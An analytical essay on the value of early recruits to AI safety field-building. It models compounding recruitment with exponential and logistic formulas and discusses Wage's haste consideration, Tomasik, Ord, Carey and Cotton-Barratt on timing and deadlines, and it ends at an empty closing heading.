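# Compounding growth and the value of early AI safety recruits

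## Why the value of an early recruit is disputed

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Some of it deals with today's chatbots and agents, but much of it examines how people could trust more capable future systems. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, focuses on this forward-looking part, AI existential safety, which aims to prevent AI from posing risks to humanity at least as severe as extinction. Alignment is a recurring idea in that history. An AI system is aligned with a person or institution if it behaves according to their values, and much technical safety work tries to align systems or check whether they are aligned.

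Field-building is work that brings people into AI safety or trains, funds or organizes them; some funders call it capacity-building. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, gives examples including research fellowships, university clubs, conferences, shared offices, videos for the general public and grantmaking. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) is the largest funder of AI safety work. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Asya Bergal (2026), who works there, puts her team's 2025 grants at over $150 million.

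80,000 Hours counts a few dozen people working full time on the risks of advanced AI in 2017 and over a thousand by 2025. Young researchers can now train, find funding and publish without leaving the field, which Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes as a radical experiment in how to organize science. This also means that earlier members supply much of what later members need.

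### Credit and blame

People who care about AI risk disagree about whether the early effort to draw attention to it did more good than harm. The effort helped create a research field, but it also seems to have brought people and money into building AI. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on the danger from machines far cleverer than people, in 2014, and OpenAI was founded with support from Elon Musk and Sam Altman the next year.

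Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was among the first to warn of such machines, gets credit for his influence on AI safety and blame for speeding up AI development. Alton's *The end is nigh* describes him as a key influence on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and on the rationalists, an overlapping community interested in clear thinking. According to Bergal, many of the people now doing useful safety work entered the field through effective altruism before 2023. But in February 2023 Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", referring to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. The post, which the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023) reproduced, also credits him with helping the AI company DeepMind get funding and with a critical part in the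 decision to start OpenAI.

Altman was answering a critic, and a founder's memory of what inspired him is weak evidence about what he would have done without that inspiration. The DeepMind story is more concrete. DT Next reports that Yudkowsky introduced the company's founders to the investor Peter Thiel in 2010, when few investors took general AI seriously.

In *What just happened?* (2026), Richard Ngo spreads the blame much more widely. He has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, and he argues that alignment researchers played a major role in pushing AI forward at those two companies and at Anthropic. He doesn't claim to be confident that the speed-up was bad for the world, but he argues that people who tend to bring about the opposite of what they intended can't be trusted with great power. Bergal's best guess is that the work of groups concerned with global catastrophic risks has been very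 positive on net, despite substantial negatives. She calls this a personal judgement and mostly leaves the arguments against it for another occasion.

Neither of them puts the good and the harm on a common scale. One way to try is to compare the time lost with the researchers gained. Suppose the early effort brought advanced AI forward by a year. Everyone in the safety field then has one less year to work before the deadline, the date after which further human safety research no longer affects the outcome. Whether enough researchers joined because of the effort to make up for that year depends heavily on how much each one is worth, and in particular on whether to count only an early recruit's own career or also the careers of people who later join because of them.

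### One career or many

A researcher-year is one person working full time on AI safety for one year. Headcounts of the field use full-time equivalents (FTE), so two people working half time count as one. A field of 1,000 FTE produces 1,000 researcher-years each year.

A recruit who works in the field for ten years and then leaves is worth 10 researcher-years on the simplest count. If the recruit also brings in two other people at the end of year five, and each works for the remaining five years, the total is 20. The field-growth multiplier is the total researcher-years that result from one recruit, including the work of later recruits, divided by the recruit's own years. It is 2 in this example, and 1 for a recruit who brings in nobody.

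This difference also changes how many early recruits it would take to make up for the lost year. If the field has 1,000 FTE when the deadline arrives, losing the final year means losing 1,000 researcher-years. Making that up would take 100 additional early recruits if each adds 10 researcher-years, or 50 if each adds 20. This number is the exchange rate between time and researchers. The figures are illustrative, but in general the exchange rate halves when the multiplier doubles. Someone who thinks the multiplier is 1 and someone who thinks it is 10 can therefore agree on how much AI sped up and still reach opposite conclusions about the early effort.

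All of this assumes that the two later recruits would otherwise have stayed away. A person or programme should be credited only with the difference from the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without them. If both people would have entered the field on their own two years later, our recruit added only four years of their work, two from each, and the multiplier drops from 2 to 1.4. Cases like this seem to be common. Julian Hazell, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, told Bergal that he would probably have ended up in the field regardless, but that a grant and a fellowship made him useful much sooner. The same applies to the recruit's own ten years, since another candidate might have filled the job. 80,000 Hours argues that the best applicant for a safety post is often much better than the second best. If so, the recruit still makes a real difference, but a smaller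 one than the full ten years.

The estimated impact of BlueDot Impact, an organization that runs courses on AI safety, depends heavily on how much its courses changed people's chances of joining the field. According to 80,000 Hours, the courses have reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time jobs in AI safety. If the courses made each of those people about 10% more likely to join, BlueDot is responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. That is about 14 for each of its seven staff, far more than any of them could have contributed by doing research alone. But the 10% is an assumption, and at 1% the figure would be about 1.4 careers each, which is hardly better than doing the work directly. The count of nearly 1,000 is also a little odd, because if the whole field numbers only slightly over a thousand, most of it must have taken a BlueDot course. More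 likely, the two counts define the field differently, and plenty of people take an introductory course after they have already decided to join.

### Persuading, training and founding

An early recruit can add later researchers by persuading people, by training them, or by founding organizations that employ them.

Persuading someone else to do safety work is the simplest case, and Bergal starts with it. If you spend a little time getting an equally talented friend to do safety work for the rest of their life, instead of spending that time on safety work yourself, you nearly double what your career achieves. She notes that this holds only if people as talented as you can be persuaded. It also depends on how good your own work would have been in the time you gave up. Books, blogs and videos can persuade people too. A few writers have moved a great many people this way, but Bergal warns that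 most people who produce such material should expect few readers.

Training turns interest into the ability to do the work. The best-known example is MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, but ordinary research jobs also provide some training. An academic can spend most of the week on research and still train dozens of students over a career. The distinction between researchers and field-builders is therefore blurry, and a researcher who has never thought of recruiting anyone may still have a multiplier above 1.

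Founding new organizations matters because trained people need somewhere to work. Marius Hobbhahn argued in *There should be more AI safety orgs* that there was a lot of unused talent and that existing organizations were not growing fast enough to absorb it. He had just started one himself and says that this biases him. Ryan Kidd (2025), in *AI safety undervalues founders*, gives figures from MATS, which he helps to run. Applications from would-be mentors were growing by a factor of 1.5 a year and applications from would-be fellows faster still, while the number of working researchers grew by a factor of only 1.25. Kidd concludes that founders and training programmes are the main constraint. A reply to his post objects that a few existing employers, such as Anthropic and DeepMind, can take on huge numbers of people, though the critic also thinks that supplying many of those employers with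 staff would have quite bad consequences.

Hobbhahn's own career involved all three. In his first week at university, in 2015, someone handed him a copy of *Superintelligence*. In 2022 he began doing safety research on the side with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. He joined MATS in early 2023 and then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. He told Bergal that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". This is an example of compounding, since MATS began as a part-time project run by Stanford students and within a couple of years had helped produce a research organization with its own staff.

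Apollo's founding also shows how the same impact can be counted more than once. Hobbhahn credits MATS, the grant, the people who encouraged him, and the philanthropists who provided Apollo's starting capital. Suppose that Apollo would not exist if any one of these had been missing. Then each, considered alone, could be credited with every researcher-year that Apollo ever produces, and the credits would add up to several times the work Apollo actually does. A multiplier can therefore be right for one recruit and still give a nonsensical total when multiplied by the number of people who joined early.

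The three channels also depend on each other. Someone who is persuaded but finds no mentor and no job adds no researcher-years, and a new organization without suitable candidates can't hire. For example, 80,000 Hours reports that one round of a policy fellowship at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, drew thousands of applications, while the institute's advertisement for someone to help run the fellowship drew only a few qualified people. In a case like that, one more organizer may be worth much more than one more persuaded applicant, who adds very little. The shortage may have been different in 2015, when hardly anyone had heard the argument.

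### What the answer turns on

Small changes to the ten-year example greatly affect the multiplier. If each of the two later recruits brings in two more people after two and a half years, and those four work until year ten, the four add another ten researcher-years, for a total of 30 and a multiplier of 3. Another round on the same pattern adds ten more. Estimating the multiplier therefore requires knowing how fast members actually recruit others and whether those recruits do the same. The same question underlies the haste consideration, the argument that recruits matter more the earlier they join because they have longer to recruit others.

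Some of the people early recruits brought into the field might have joined anyway. Someone who entered in 2015 because of a friend might otherwise have entered in 2023 because of ChatGPT, in which case the friend's influence added eight years of work. For someone who joined in 2022, it would have added only one. 80,000 Hours attributes part of the field's growth to the general surge of interest in AI, and the larger that part is, the less growth can be credited to early recruits.

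The value of an early recruit also depends on when growth stops. Recruiting can't continue forever, because the field may run short of suitable people, mentors or jobs, or the deadline may come first. If the deadline falls at the end of year five in the example, the two later recruits never start, however persuasive the first recruit was, and the multiplier is back to 1.

A count of researcher-years also treats every year as equal, whatever the later recruits work on. A commenter on Kidd's post calls multiplier effects "difficult to get and easy to overestimate", arguing that newcomers tend to drift from the right problem to an easier and ultimately useless one. If that is right, the real gain from a multiplier of 2 may be close to zero. Some recruits may also end up in capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful rather than safer. If one of the two later recruits does that, the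 example falls to 15 years of safety research. The other five years count against that total, and their harm could be larger or smaller than the good that five years of safety research would have done.

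## The exponential model of recruits who recruit others

The haste consideration comes from a short post of that name that Matt Wage wrote for 80,000 Hours in 2012. The post is about effective altruists in general, not AI safety researchers. Wage's argument starts from a guess that most people, if they put all their effort into persuasion and were strategic about it, would need less than two years to win over one person at least as effective at improving the world as they are.

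He then compares two lives. In the first, you do nothing altruistic for two years, then do as much good as you can for the rest of your life. In the second, you spend those two years persuading people, win over one person who would otherwise have done nothing altruistic, and then stop. That person does at least as much good as you would have done by starting late, so two years of persuasion are worth at least as much as the rest of your career.

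Wage concludes that anyone doing altruistic work should ask whether it is better than persuading others. He also concludes that the next two years plausibly matter more than all the years after them combined. If so, spending a few years studying without doing anything altruistic is a major drawback of a career, however good the career is afterwards.

Many people object that you might do better by starting late and then persuading ten people. Wage answers that the person you win over is assumed to be at least as good at improving the world as you are, so if you would have persuaded ten people, your recruit will do something at least as valuable. This is correct, but it makes the guess of two years harder to believe, because someone who could recruit ten people has to find another person who could do the same, and such people are much rarer than those who would simply do good work. Wage offers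 no data on how long the search takes.

The comparison also leaves out the two years of useful work that the persuader gives up, which are a small loss in a forty-year career but a large one near a deadline. If four years remain, a researcher who spends two of them persuading a friend loses two researcher-years and gains two from the friend, so the total is the same as if they had kept working. If less than four years remain, persuading the friend reduces the total.

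### From one recruit to a formula

Brian Tomasik, in *The Haste Consideration, Revisited*, restates the argument as a yearly rate of return, r, like the return on an investment. If it takes N years to create another person like yourself, then

(1 + r)^N = 2

With Wage's two years, r is about 41%. If it takes five years, r is about 15%.

The same idea gives the number of researcher-years that follow from one recruit. The internal growth rate, a, is the yearly rate at which existing members add people who would not otherwise have joined, less the rate at which members leave. Suppose that one person joins today and that the group of people who trace back to them, including the recruit, always grows in proportion to its size. After t years the group has e^(at) members on average, where e is about 2.718. Each member contributes one researcher-year per year, so adding up all the years until the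 deadline T gives

researcher-years = (e^(aT) − 1) / a

As a approaches zero, the formula approaches T, the recruit's own work if they stay until the deadline. Dividing the formula by T therefore gives the field-growth multiplier for a recruit who stays.

If growth is 21% a year, a is about 0.19, since e^0.19 is about 1.21. The 21% is a trial value, because only evidence about how people joined can show how large a really is. At this rate, one recruit leads to about 30 researcher-years over ten years, 86 over fifteen and 232 over twenty. Without compounding, the totals would be 10, 15 and 20, so compounding multiplies them by about 3, nearly 6 and nearly 12.

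The total also depends heavily on the growth rate. Growth of 10% gives about 17 researcher-years over ten years, while Wage's 41% gives about 89. At 21%, half of the 30 researcher-years fall in the last three years, when the group is largest. Other people do most of the work that the model credits to an early recruit, and they do it shortly before the deadline.

The formula assumes that every later member has exactly one recruiter. This avoids the double counting that came up with Apollo Research, but only by ignoring that several people and programmes often share the credit for one member. Someone still has to divide that credit before choosing a value for a.

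### Recruiting first and doing research later

So far the model assumes that members recruit alongside their research. Wage's guess is about persuading people full time, and a person who does that produces no research. At some point it must therefore be better to stop recruiting.

Suppose that a full-time recruiter brings in p people a year on average, and that each of them immediately starts recruiting full time as well. After s years the group has e^(ps) members. If all of them then switch to research for the remaining T − s years, they produce e^(ps) × (T − s) researcher-years. Recruiting for a little longer makes the group larger but leaves it less time for research. These two effects balance when the time left equals 1/p. The best plan is therefore to recruit until 1/p years before the deadline and do research from then on, which yields

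researcher-years = e^(pT − 1) / p

With p = 0.5 and ten years to go, the group recruits for eight years, grows to about 55 people and then does research for two years. This produces about 109 researcher-years, compared with 10 for one person who does research throughout.

If pT is below 1, the best plan is not to recruit, because someone who would bring in less than one person in the remaining time does more by using that time for research. The table gives the researcher-years from the best plan for several recruiting rates.

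| People recruited per full-time year (p) | 5 years left | 10 years left | 20 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 (no recruiting) | 10 (no recruiting) | 27 |
| 0.2 | 5 (no recruiting) | 14 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 5.5 | 25 | 495 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 109 | 16,206 |

The last figure is absurd, since it would require one person to grow into a group of about 8,000 researchers in eighteen years, with nobody doing any research in the meantime. Even the more modest 109 depends on which of two readings one gives Wage's guess of "less than two years". If it means a rate of half a person a year, a recruit can join in the first month and start recruiting at once, which speeds up the group's growth. If every recruit instead takes a full two years, the group doubles only every two years. It then reaches 16 people after eight years and produces 32 researcher-years, less than a third of 109.

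Biologists have studied the same problem in insects. A wasp or bumblebee colony that lives for one season can raise workers, which help raise more young, or males and females that will reproduce. *Adaptive dynamic resource allocation in annual eusocial insects* (Mitesser, Weissel and colleagues, 2007) describes the classic solution by Macevicz and Oster, in which the colony raises only workers and then switches abruptly to raising only reproductive offspring. The best time to switch depends on the length of the season and the workers' productivity and death rate. If the season's length varies from year to year, the colony should switch earlier, because a colony that is still raising only workers when the season ends leaves no descendants.

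Many real colonies don't follow this plan. They shift gradually, raising both kinds of offspring for a while. Mitesser and colleagues calculated that ordinary variation in the length of the season is not enough to explain this. They suggest that the cause might be conflict between the queen and her workers, or growth that isn't exponential. The abrupt switch is best in the simple model, but a mixture may be best once growth slows as a group gets bigger.

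In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord argued for a similar order of work, partly for a different reason. He compares thinking about distant risks to being nearsighted. Research done decades ahead may address the wrong risk, address it in the wrong way, or duplicate what others would have done anyway. He thinks it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 would have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, whereas labour spent on growth or choosing a better direction could produce ten times as much value. He writes that an early hour of movement building could well lead to a hundred extra hours of later work.

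Ord assumed that most of the risk from AI lay 25 to 35 years away. He also expected the best career advice to shift from movement building to specialist technical work. His estimates therefore don't directly apply to someone who expects a deadline in five or ten years. With five years left, even a person who can recruit 0.3 people a year gains almost nothing by recruiting first.

### The activists of 1975

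Tomasik tests the haste consideration by applying it to the past. Suppose an activist movement in the 1970s was growing by 50% a year. By the same reasoning, a year of work for it in 1975 was worth 1.5^10, or about 58, years of work in 1985, and 1.5^30, or over 190,000, years of work in 2005. Tomasik asks whether one activist in your parents' generation can really have mattered as much as almost 200,000 in your own. Wage's rate, a doubling every two years, still gives a ratio of about 33,000 over thirty years.

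Tomasik allows that a few people may come close. He mentions the philosopher Peter Singer, who helped found the modern Western animal-rights movement and whose work in the 1970s could have led to work by hundreds of thousands of people within a few decades. But he thinks such cases are extremely rare, and he presumes that the movement would have emerged without Singer, perhaps slightly smaller or a few years later. If so, even Singer added far fewer people to the movement than the number who came after him.

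The example is a strong argument against assuming that fast growth lasts for decades, but a weaker one against compounding over shorter periods. At 21% a year, the activist of 1975 would still be worth about 300 people in 2005, which is hard to believe. But an activist of 1995 would be worth about 7, which is not obviously wrong. So how much the example should worry someone who counts on compounding in AI safety depends on how long they expect growth to continue.

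The growth of effective altruism is a more direct test, because Wage was writing about it. According to *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong*, a post written nine years after his, the movement grew by more than 50% a year around 2010 but only by around 10% a year in 2018–2020. Someone who assumed that growth would stay at 50% a year would have expected one member to become about 58 in ten years, but at 10% a year one member becomes fewer than 3.

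### Why recruiters can't only recruit

In the original discussion of Wage's post, parts of which Tomasik reproduces, Ord rejected the comparison between a pyramid scheme and a chain of people who recruit others. In a pyramid scheme, each level benefits from the people below it, and the scheme fails many of its members because the population is finite. When people recruit others to a cause, no private benefit passes up the chain, and Ord describes the result as just a group of people working together. He gives the example of Google, whose founders would have been foolish to spend all their time writing code. They also had to hire people to write code, and then people to hire others.

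But Ord also thinks that a movement which only recruits would not grow much for long, even if it promised to start the real work later. It would persuade far more people if it spent a large part of its time, maybe half, on what he calls first-order work, the work the movement exists to do. This is a serious objection to recruiting for eight years and then doing research for two, because that plan assumes that p stays the same while nobody does research.

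Suppose a year of full-time recruiting brings in half a person if the movement also does visible research, but only a quarter of a person if it doesn't. With ten years until the deadline, recruiting first and doing research later yields about 18 researcher-years. If everyone instead splits their time equally between research and recruiting, they produce about 22, or about 28 if they switch to full-time research for the last two years. In this example, doing research from the start is better even for someone who cares only about the total by the deadline.

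Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *How valuable is movement growth?*, explains why research might help with recruiting. People who do the work show that they are committed to it and think it valuable, and their results show that productive work can be done in the area. He thinks direct work may be one of the most effective forms of movement building in areas that seem promising but have no track record. Early AI safety fits this description quite well. Ord's 2014 essay makes a similar exception for early research that gives a field academic credibility or gives potential members and donors something concrete to support.

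### Recruiters run out of friends

The exponential formula also requires people to keep recruiting at the same rate year after year. *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong* argues that recruiting instead gets harder, because your best friends are much easier to recruit than your other friends, friends of friends are easier than people further removed, and recruiting is harder after you leave university. In the writer's own experience, recruiting a few close friends as a student seems to have done much more good than direct work, while later efforts seem to have done less. The post advises some students to spend about a month recruiting and others about a year.

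A limit on how many people each member can recruit makes a large difference over long periods. In the version where recruiting one person takes two full years, one person leads to 32 researcher-years in ten years and 1,024 in twenty if everyone can keep recruiting. If each person can recruit only one other and must then do research, the best total falls to 22 researcher-years in ten years and 92 in twenty. The field still grows, but by one person every two years instead of doubling. Growth is exponential only if members recruit, on average, more than one person each before they run out of people to persuade.

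Later recruits may also be less effective than earlier ones. Zander Redwood, another commenter on Wage's post, argued that the members effective altruist groups attracted in their first years would be the "lowest hanging fruit", since they were the most enthusiastic and had some of the brightest prospects. Wage's argument holds only if each recruit is at least as good as the person who recruited them. If recruits get a little worse at each step, the number of people can keep growing while each new person adds less value. Cotton-Barratt wrote in 2017 that larger movements spend more effort on communication and coordination, so doubling a movement's size might do much less than double its value.

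*How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong* also argues that recruits don't keep up when the recruiter's ideas change. A commenter replies with an example. Suppose you expect a year of recruiting to produce two years of work on some cause. Five years later you decide another cause is ten times as valuable, but only a quarter of your recruits move to it with you. You now get only six months of work on the new cause, but that is worth five years on the old one, so recruiting has turned out better than you expected. The counterargument is that recruits in practice change their minds only a little, and that people who spend their time recruiting have less time to question their own ideas. The example would not work if only 1% of recruits moved.

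### What is left of the argument

The rule about when to recruit holds up better than the exponential totals if recruits don't recruit others. Suppose only the first person recruits, and everyone they bring in goes straight into research. With p = 0.5 and ten years to go, that person should still recruit for eight years and then do research, as before. With or without compounding, a year of recruiting near the end beats a year of research only if the people it brings in have enough time left to make up for it. The total, however, is 26 researcher-years instead of 109. Someone who doubts that recruits will recruit others can therefore still have good reason to recruit, if they would bring in clearly more than one person as good as themselves in the time that remains.

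Ord calls it "pretty solid and uncontroversial" that movement building could easily be the most important work at the start of a movement. Cotton-Barratt agrees that the effects of movement building on growth are a key consideration for a young movement, but he thinks direct work is usually better once a movement is relatively mature. These views make a multiplier above 1 plausible for early recruits to AI safety, but they don't support giving the same multiplier to people who join now.

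Ord also distinguishes the value of growth from the value of haste, which depends on whether people become harder to recruit as the movement grows. He points out that if only four people would ever be interested in a cause, one might be able to convince them all early or later. Recruiting them early then adds a few years of their work without increasing the total number of recruits.

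## How a ceiling and a deadline change the result

A cause that appeals to only a limited number of people can't keep growing exponentially. Its growth has to slow as it approaches the ceiling, K, the largest size it can reach. The usual way to describe this is the logistic equation, in which a field of N people grows each year by

N' = aN(1 − N/K)

While N is small compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and the field grows at the internal growth rate a, as in the exponential model. The field adds people fastest when it reaches half its ceiling. After that it adds fewer each year, and it stops growing at K.

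In the exponential model, one more person at the start makes the field larger in every later year, by a growing amount. But in the logistic model, the field ends up at the ceiling K either way, and the extra person only gets it there sooner.

### A head start of one period

Tomasik illustrates this with a made-up series that grows from 1 to 2, 4, 7, 14, 24, 36 and 46, then stays at 50 for the remaining 15 of 23 periods, for a total of 884. If it starts one period ahead, at 2, the total over 23 periods is 933, or 5.5% more. Someone who saw only the first few periods, when the numbers roughly doubled each time, would have expected an increase of nearly 100%.

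The 5.5% increase depends on how long the flat part lasts. If everything ended after five periods, the head start would raise the total from 28 to 51, or 82%. After ten periods, it would raise the total from 234 to 283, or 21%. The absolute gain is 49 after both ten and 23 periods.

If the series represents a movement's growth, one extra person at the start adds 49 person-periods of work. That person would do 23 by staying to the end, so the field-growth multiplier is just over 2. If the movement had doubled in all 23 periods, the extra person would have added more than 8 million person-periods. The ceiling prevents that absurd total, but the multiplier is still well above 1.

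### What one more person adds

The gain of 49 is the final size, 50, minus the starting size, 1. The same thing happens whenever growth depends only on the field's current size N, so that N' = f(N).

A field of N0 people takes about 1/f(N0) years to gain its next member. Adding one person today puts the field where it would otherwise have been 1/f(N0) years later, and because growth depends only on size, the field stays that far ahead. The whole curve moves earlier. By the deadline T, the field has missed a short stretch of time at its starting size and gained an equally short stretch at its final size, N(T). The extra person therefore adds

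researcher-years = (N(T) − N0) / f(N0)

With exponential growth, this reduces to the earlier formula, (e^(aT) − 1)/a. With logistic growth, N(T) approaches K as T increases, and the result approaches K/(a × N0).

A field of 50 people with a ceiling of 10,000 and a = 0.2 grows about 22% a year at first. It adds about ten people in its first year, so one extra recruit moves the growth curve earlier by a tenth of a year, or about five weeks. Five extra weeks with 10,000 researchers adds about 1,000 researcher-years, but the field takes decades to get that large.

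| Years until the deadline | Researcher-years with no ceiling | With a ceiling of 10,000 | Multiplier with the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 32 | 31 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 268 | 211 | 11 |
| 30 | 2,012 | 668 | 22 |
| 40 | 14,900 | 937 | 23 |

With ten years left, the ceiling removes one researcher-year out of 32, so someone who expects a near deadline can almost ignore the ceiling. That deadline also limits the multiplier to about 3. A multiplier in the hundreds requires both several decades and a much higher ceiling.

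Tomasik applies similar reasoning to AI. If the arrival of AGI fixes which values shape the future, activism matters only until then, and its effect depends on how much support the movement has at that moment. Starting a year or two earlier helps considerably if the movement is still growing steeply when AGI arrives, but much less if it has levelled off. In the example above, one recruit makes the field larger by about 7 people in year 10, about 50 in year 26, when the field is growing fastest, and less than one by year 60.

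Later recruits add less. In the long run, a recruit's value is inversely proportional to the size of the field they join, so someone who joins a field of 1,000 with the same ceiling eventually adds 50 researcher-years instead of 1,000. Once the field passes half its ceiling, the multiplier for a new recruit falls below 1, because the recruit partly takes a place that someone else would have filled. If the ceiling were only 2,000, someone who joined a field of 1,000 and worked for ten years would add fewer than eight researcher-years.

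This result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that growth depends only on the field's size. But people who entered the field because of ChatGPT came when it was released, and one more recruit in 2015 would not have made them come five weeks earlier. The second is that early recruits can't change the ceiling. A founder who creates ten jobs that would never otherwise have existed may do more than give the field a head start, leaving it ten people larger for as long as those jobs last. Ord similarly thinks that if an organization's fundraising rises from $10,000 to $1,000,000 a year and then stays there, the change is better treated as a lasting improvement than as growth.

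Tomasik also thinks the logistic curve is too generous, because most social movements of the past no longer exist. Some achieved their goals, and others lost people's attention. If a movement rises and declines well before the deadline, a head start moves its best years earlier without adding to them.

### Why people stopped believing in haste

Ryan Carey wrote *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong* in 2021, when it seemed to him that nobody in effective altruism still believed the haste consideration. His main explanation is that ideas spread only until they have reached the people who are open to them, so earlier outreach only makes a movement reach its ceiling sooner. His evidence is the fall in effective altruism's growth after 2010, and he had seen similar patterns in AI safety.

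In the logistic equation, growth per member is a(1 − N/K). If that were exactly right, this fall from 50% to 10% would put the movement at about three-quarters of its ceiling, with room to grow by only another 30% or so. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note on when to spend resources on AI risk, puts the movement's historical growth at 10–25% a year and calls it "not implausible" that a similar pace continues for another 10–20 years. Even at 10% a year, the movement would be 2.6 times as large after ten years, which the equation allows only if the ceiling rises. AI safety grew quickly again after 2020, so a few slow years are weak evidence that a field has run out of people to recruit.

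Carey points out that close friends are the easiest to recruit. Someone who has already persuaded theirs will find the next recruit harder to get, even in a tiny field, so a can fall long before N is near K. The logistic equation leaves out this limit because it makes recruiting harder only as the whole field fills up.

Carey's complaint that recruits don't keep up with their recruiters' changing ideas comes from what he saw in effective altruism. The movement presented itself as a question, not a fixed ideology, but he writes that members' habits and attitudes hardened anyway. When leaders later shifted the message to what they thought were higher priorities, people complained that the new message no longer represented the movement.

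A commenter replied that this is an argument for recruiting, because recruiting leaves the choice of what to work on until later, which is most useful when ideas are improving quickly. In the commenter's example, a quarter of the recruits move to a better cause, and their work there is worth five years on the old one. The example leaves out the other recruits, who still do a year and a half of work on the old cause, bringing the total to 6.5 years. Even if nobody moved, recruiting would produce two years of work on the old cause instead of one. Recruits who refuse to switch make recruiting worse than direct work only if the old cause is worth much less than expected, or if they get in the way of the new one.

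Carey accepted the point and added a note that this reason doesn't count against the haste consideration itself. He still thinks recruiting is a bad way to deal with uncertainty, partly because he expects tension between recruits who move to a new cause and those who don't.

### When a year of work is worth most

So far every researcher-year has counted equally, whenever it falls. But the nearsightedness that Ord described in 2014 is a reason to do specific research late. He also gives several reasons to do some kinds of work early.

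- Course setting means working out whether a movement is heading in the right direction. If people are training as specialists in one risk when they should be building more general skills, they gain more the sooner they notice.
- Self-improvement is any lasting gain in ability that needs little upkeep. A student benefits from a degree for longer by getting it at the start of a career, and a movement benefits early from anything that makes it less likely to collapse.
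- Growth can compound at double-digit rates until the people who are easiest to reach have joined. Ord warns that a movement which grows too quickly may change its core values or become less stable.
- Serial depth is the need to finish one stage of work before starting the next, as with the floors of a skyscraper. Ord is least sure about this one, since the business examples he knows suggest a lead time of a couple of years at most.

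Nearsightedness is less of a problem for general-purpose resources, such as money, political influence and committed people, because they can go to whatever turns out to matter. This is his essay's best argument for early recruiting, and it doesn't depend on exponential growth.

Ord's estimate that an hour of movement building might lead to a hundred hours of later work depends on having a long time. He took his timeline of 25 to 35 years from a survey of 174 experts, whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among a group of leading AI researchers. A hundredfold return over thirty years requires growth of about 17% a year. Over ten years, it requires 58% a year, which is roughly how fast effective altruism grew at its peak.

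In 2026 a curator on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, reshared the Forum's copy of Ord's essay, which came from the Global Priorities Project, and asked whether the movement should have spent more of the past decade building funding, skills and community. One commenter considered the decade a marked success but thought the movement still didn't have enough of the talent and power that big problems demand, and that people and money had several times left projects that were good at producing growth.

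### Why early deadlines may deserve extra weight

Uncertainty about the deadline is a reason to do more research early. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, points out that many people will be able to work on a risk that arrives in fifty years, but only people working now can do anything about one that arrives soon. If AI comes soon, the total amount of safety work will be small, so each extra year of work should do more good.

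His argument relies on a particular kind of diminishing returns. If nobody knows whether a problem needs 100 researcher-years or 100,000, going from 100 to 200 might be about as likely to solve it as going from 10,000 to 20,000. The value of an extra researcher-year is then roughly proportional to 1/x, where x is the total number of researcher-years worked before the deadline.

Cotton-Barratt compares AI that arrives within twenty years of 2015 with AI that arrives in the fifty years after that. In his first model, work done today has no effect on how much others do later. The relative value of work on the early case is then the product of three ratios, for which he used median guesses from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute:

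- The early case is 0.22 times as likely as the later one.
- Work done now is 1.5 times as relevant to the early case, because people can see it more clearly.
- The later case will receive ten times as much work in total.

The product is 3.3, so work on the early case is about three times as valuable even though it is much less likely.

His second model instead assumes that work on each problem grows exponentially from the work already done on it. A 1% increase in the work done so far then means 1% more work at any later date. With these diminishing returns, the benefit of that increase doesn't depend on the deadline. The result depends on how likely each case is and how much work each has already received. In this model, work on the later case is about one and a half times as valuable.

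These numbers are rough. Most are medians of five guesses that people made without discussing them, and the guesses for the total amount of work in the later case ranged from 1.4 to 30 times the total in the early case. Cotton-Barratt writes that switching from one person's estimates to another's might reverse the conclusion. He thinks the truth lies somewhere between the two models, and that the models only weakly suggest paying more attention to early deadlines.

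In a field of 50 with no ceiling, one more person adds 2% to the total work done, whether the deadline is ten or forty years away. With a ceiling of 10,000, the recruit still adds 2% over ten years but only 0.7% over forty, even though the multiplier rises from 3 to 23. If returns diminish in the way Cotton-Barratt assumes, the recruit with the multiplier of 23 does less to solve the problem than the one with the multiplier of 3. A large multiplier means a large contribution only to the extent that the thousandth researcher is nearly as useful as the fiftieth.

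Forethought gives reasons to weight later deadlines more heavily. Money, researchers and knowledge have longer to compound, and Forethought estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be 30–50% more valuable if AI research becomes fully automated by 2035 instead of 2027. It calls some of the inputs "illegible guesses" and says that a slightly different model could change the ranking. It suggests that experienced people who can start work immediately probably achieve most by preparing for short timelines, and advises donors to focus on dates closer to 2035, when there will be more ways to spend large sums well.

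The closest thing to a full calculation is Cook and Corlouer's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022), which models a funder who can spend on research and influence now or save money for later. They guessed that the funder's capital would grow by 20% a year at first, slowing to 8.5% within ten years. For a problem of medium difficulty, the best plan was to spend about 30% of capital a year if the median date for AGI was 2030, but only about 12% if it was 2040. They put actual spending at no more than 3%. The model handles research by outsiders poorly, which they say matters most for long timelines, and its inputs are their own guesses. Still, it includes both slowing growth and an uncertain deadline, and in it a nearer deadline strongly favours using resources over growing them.

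### How many years are left to compound

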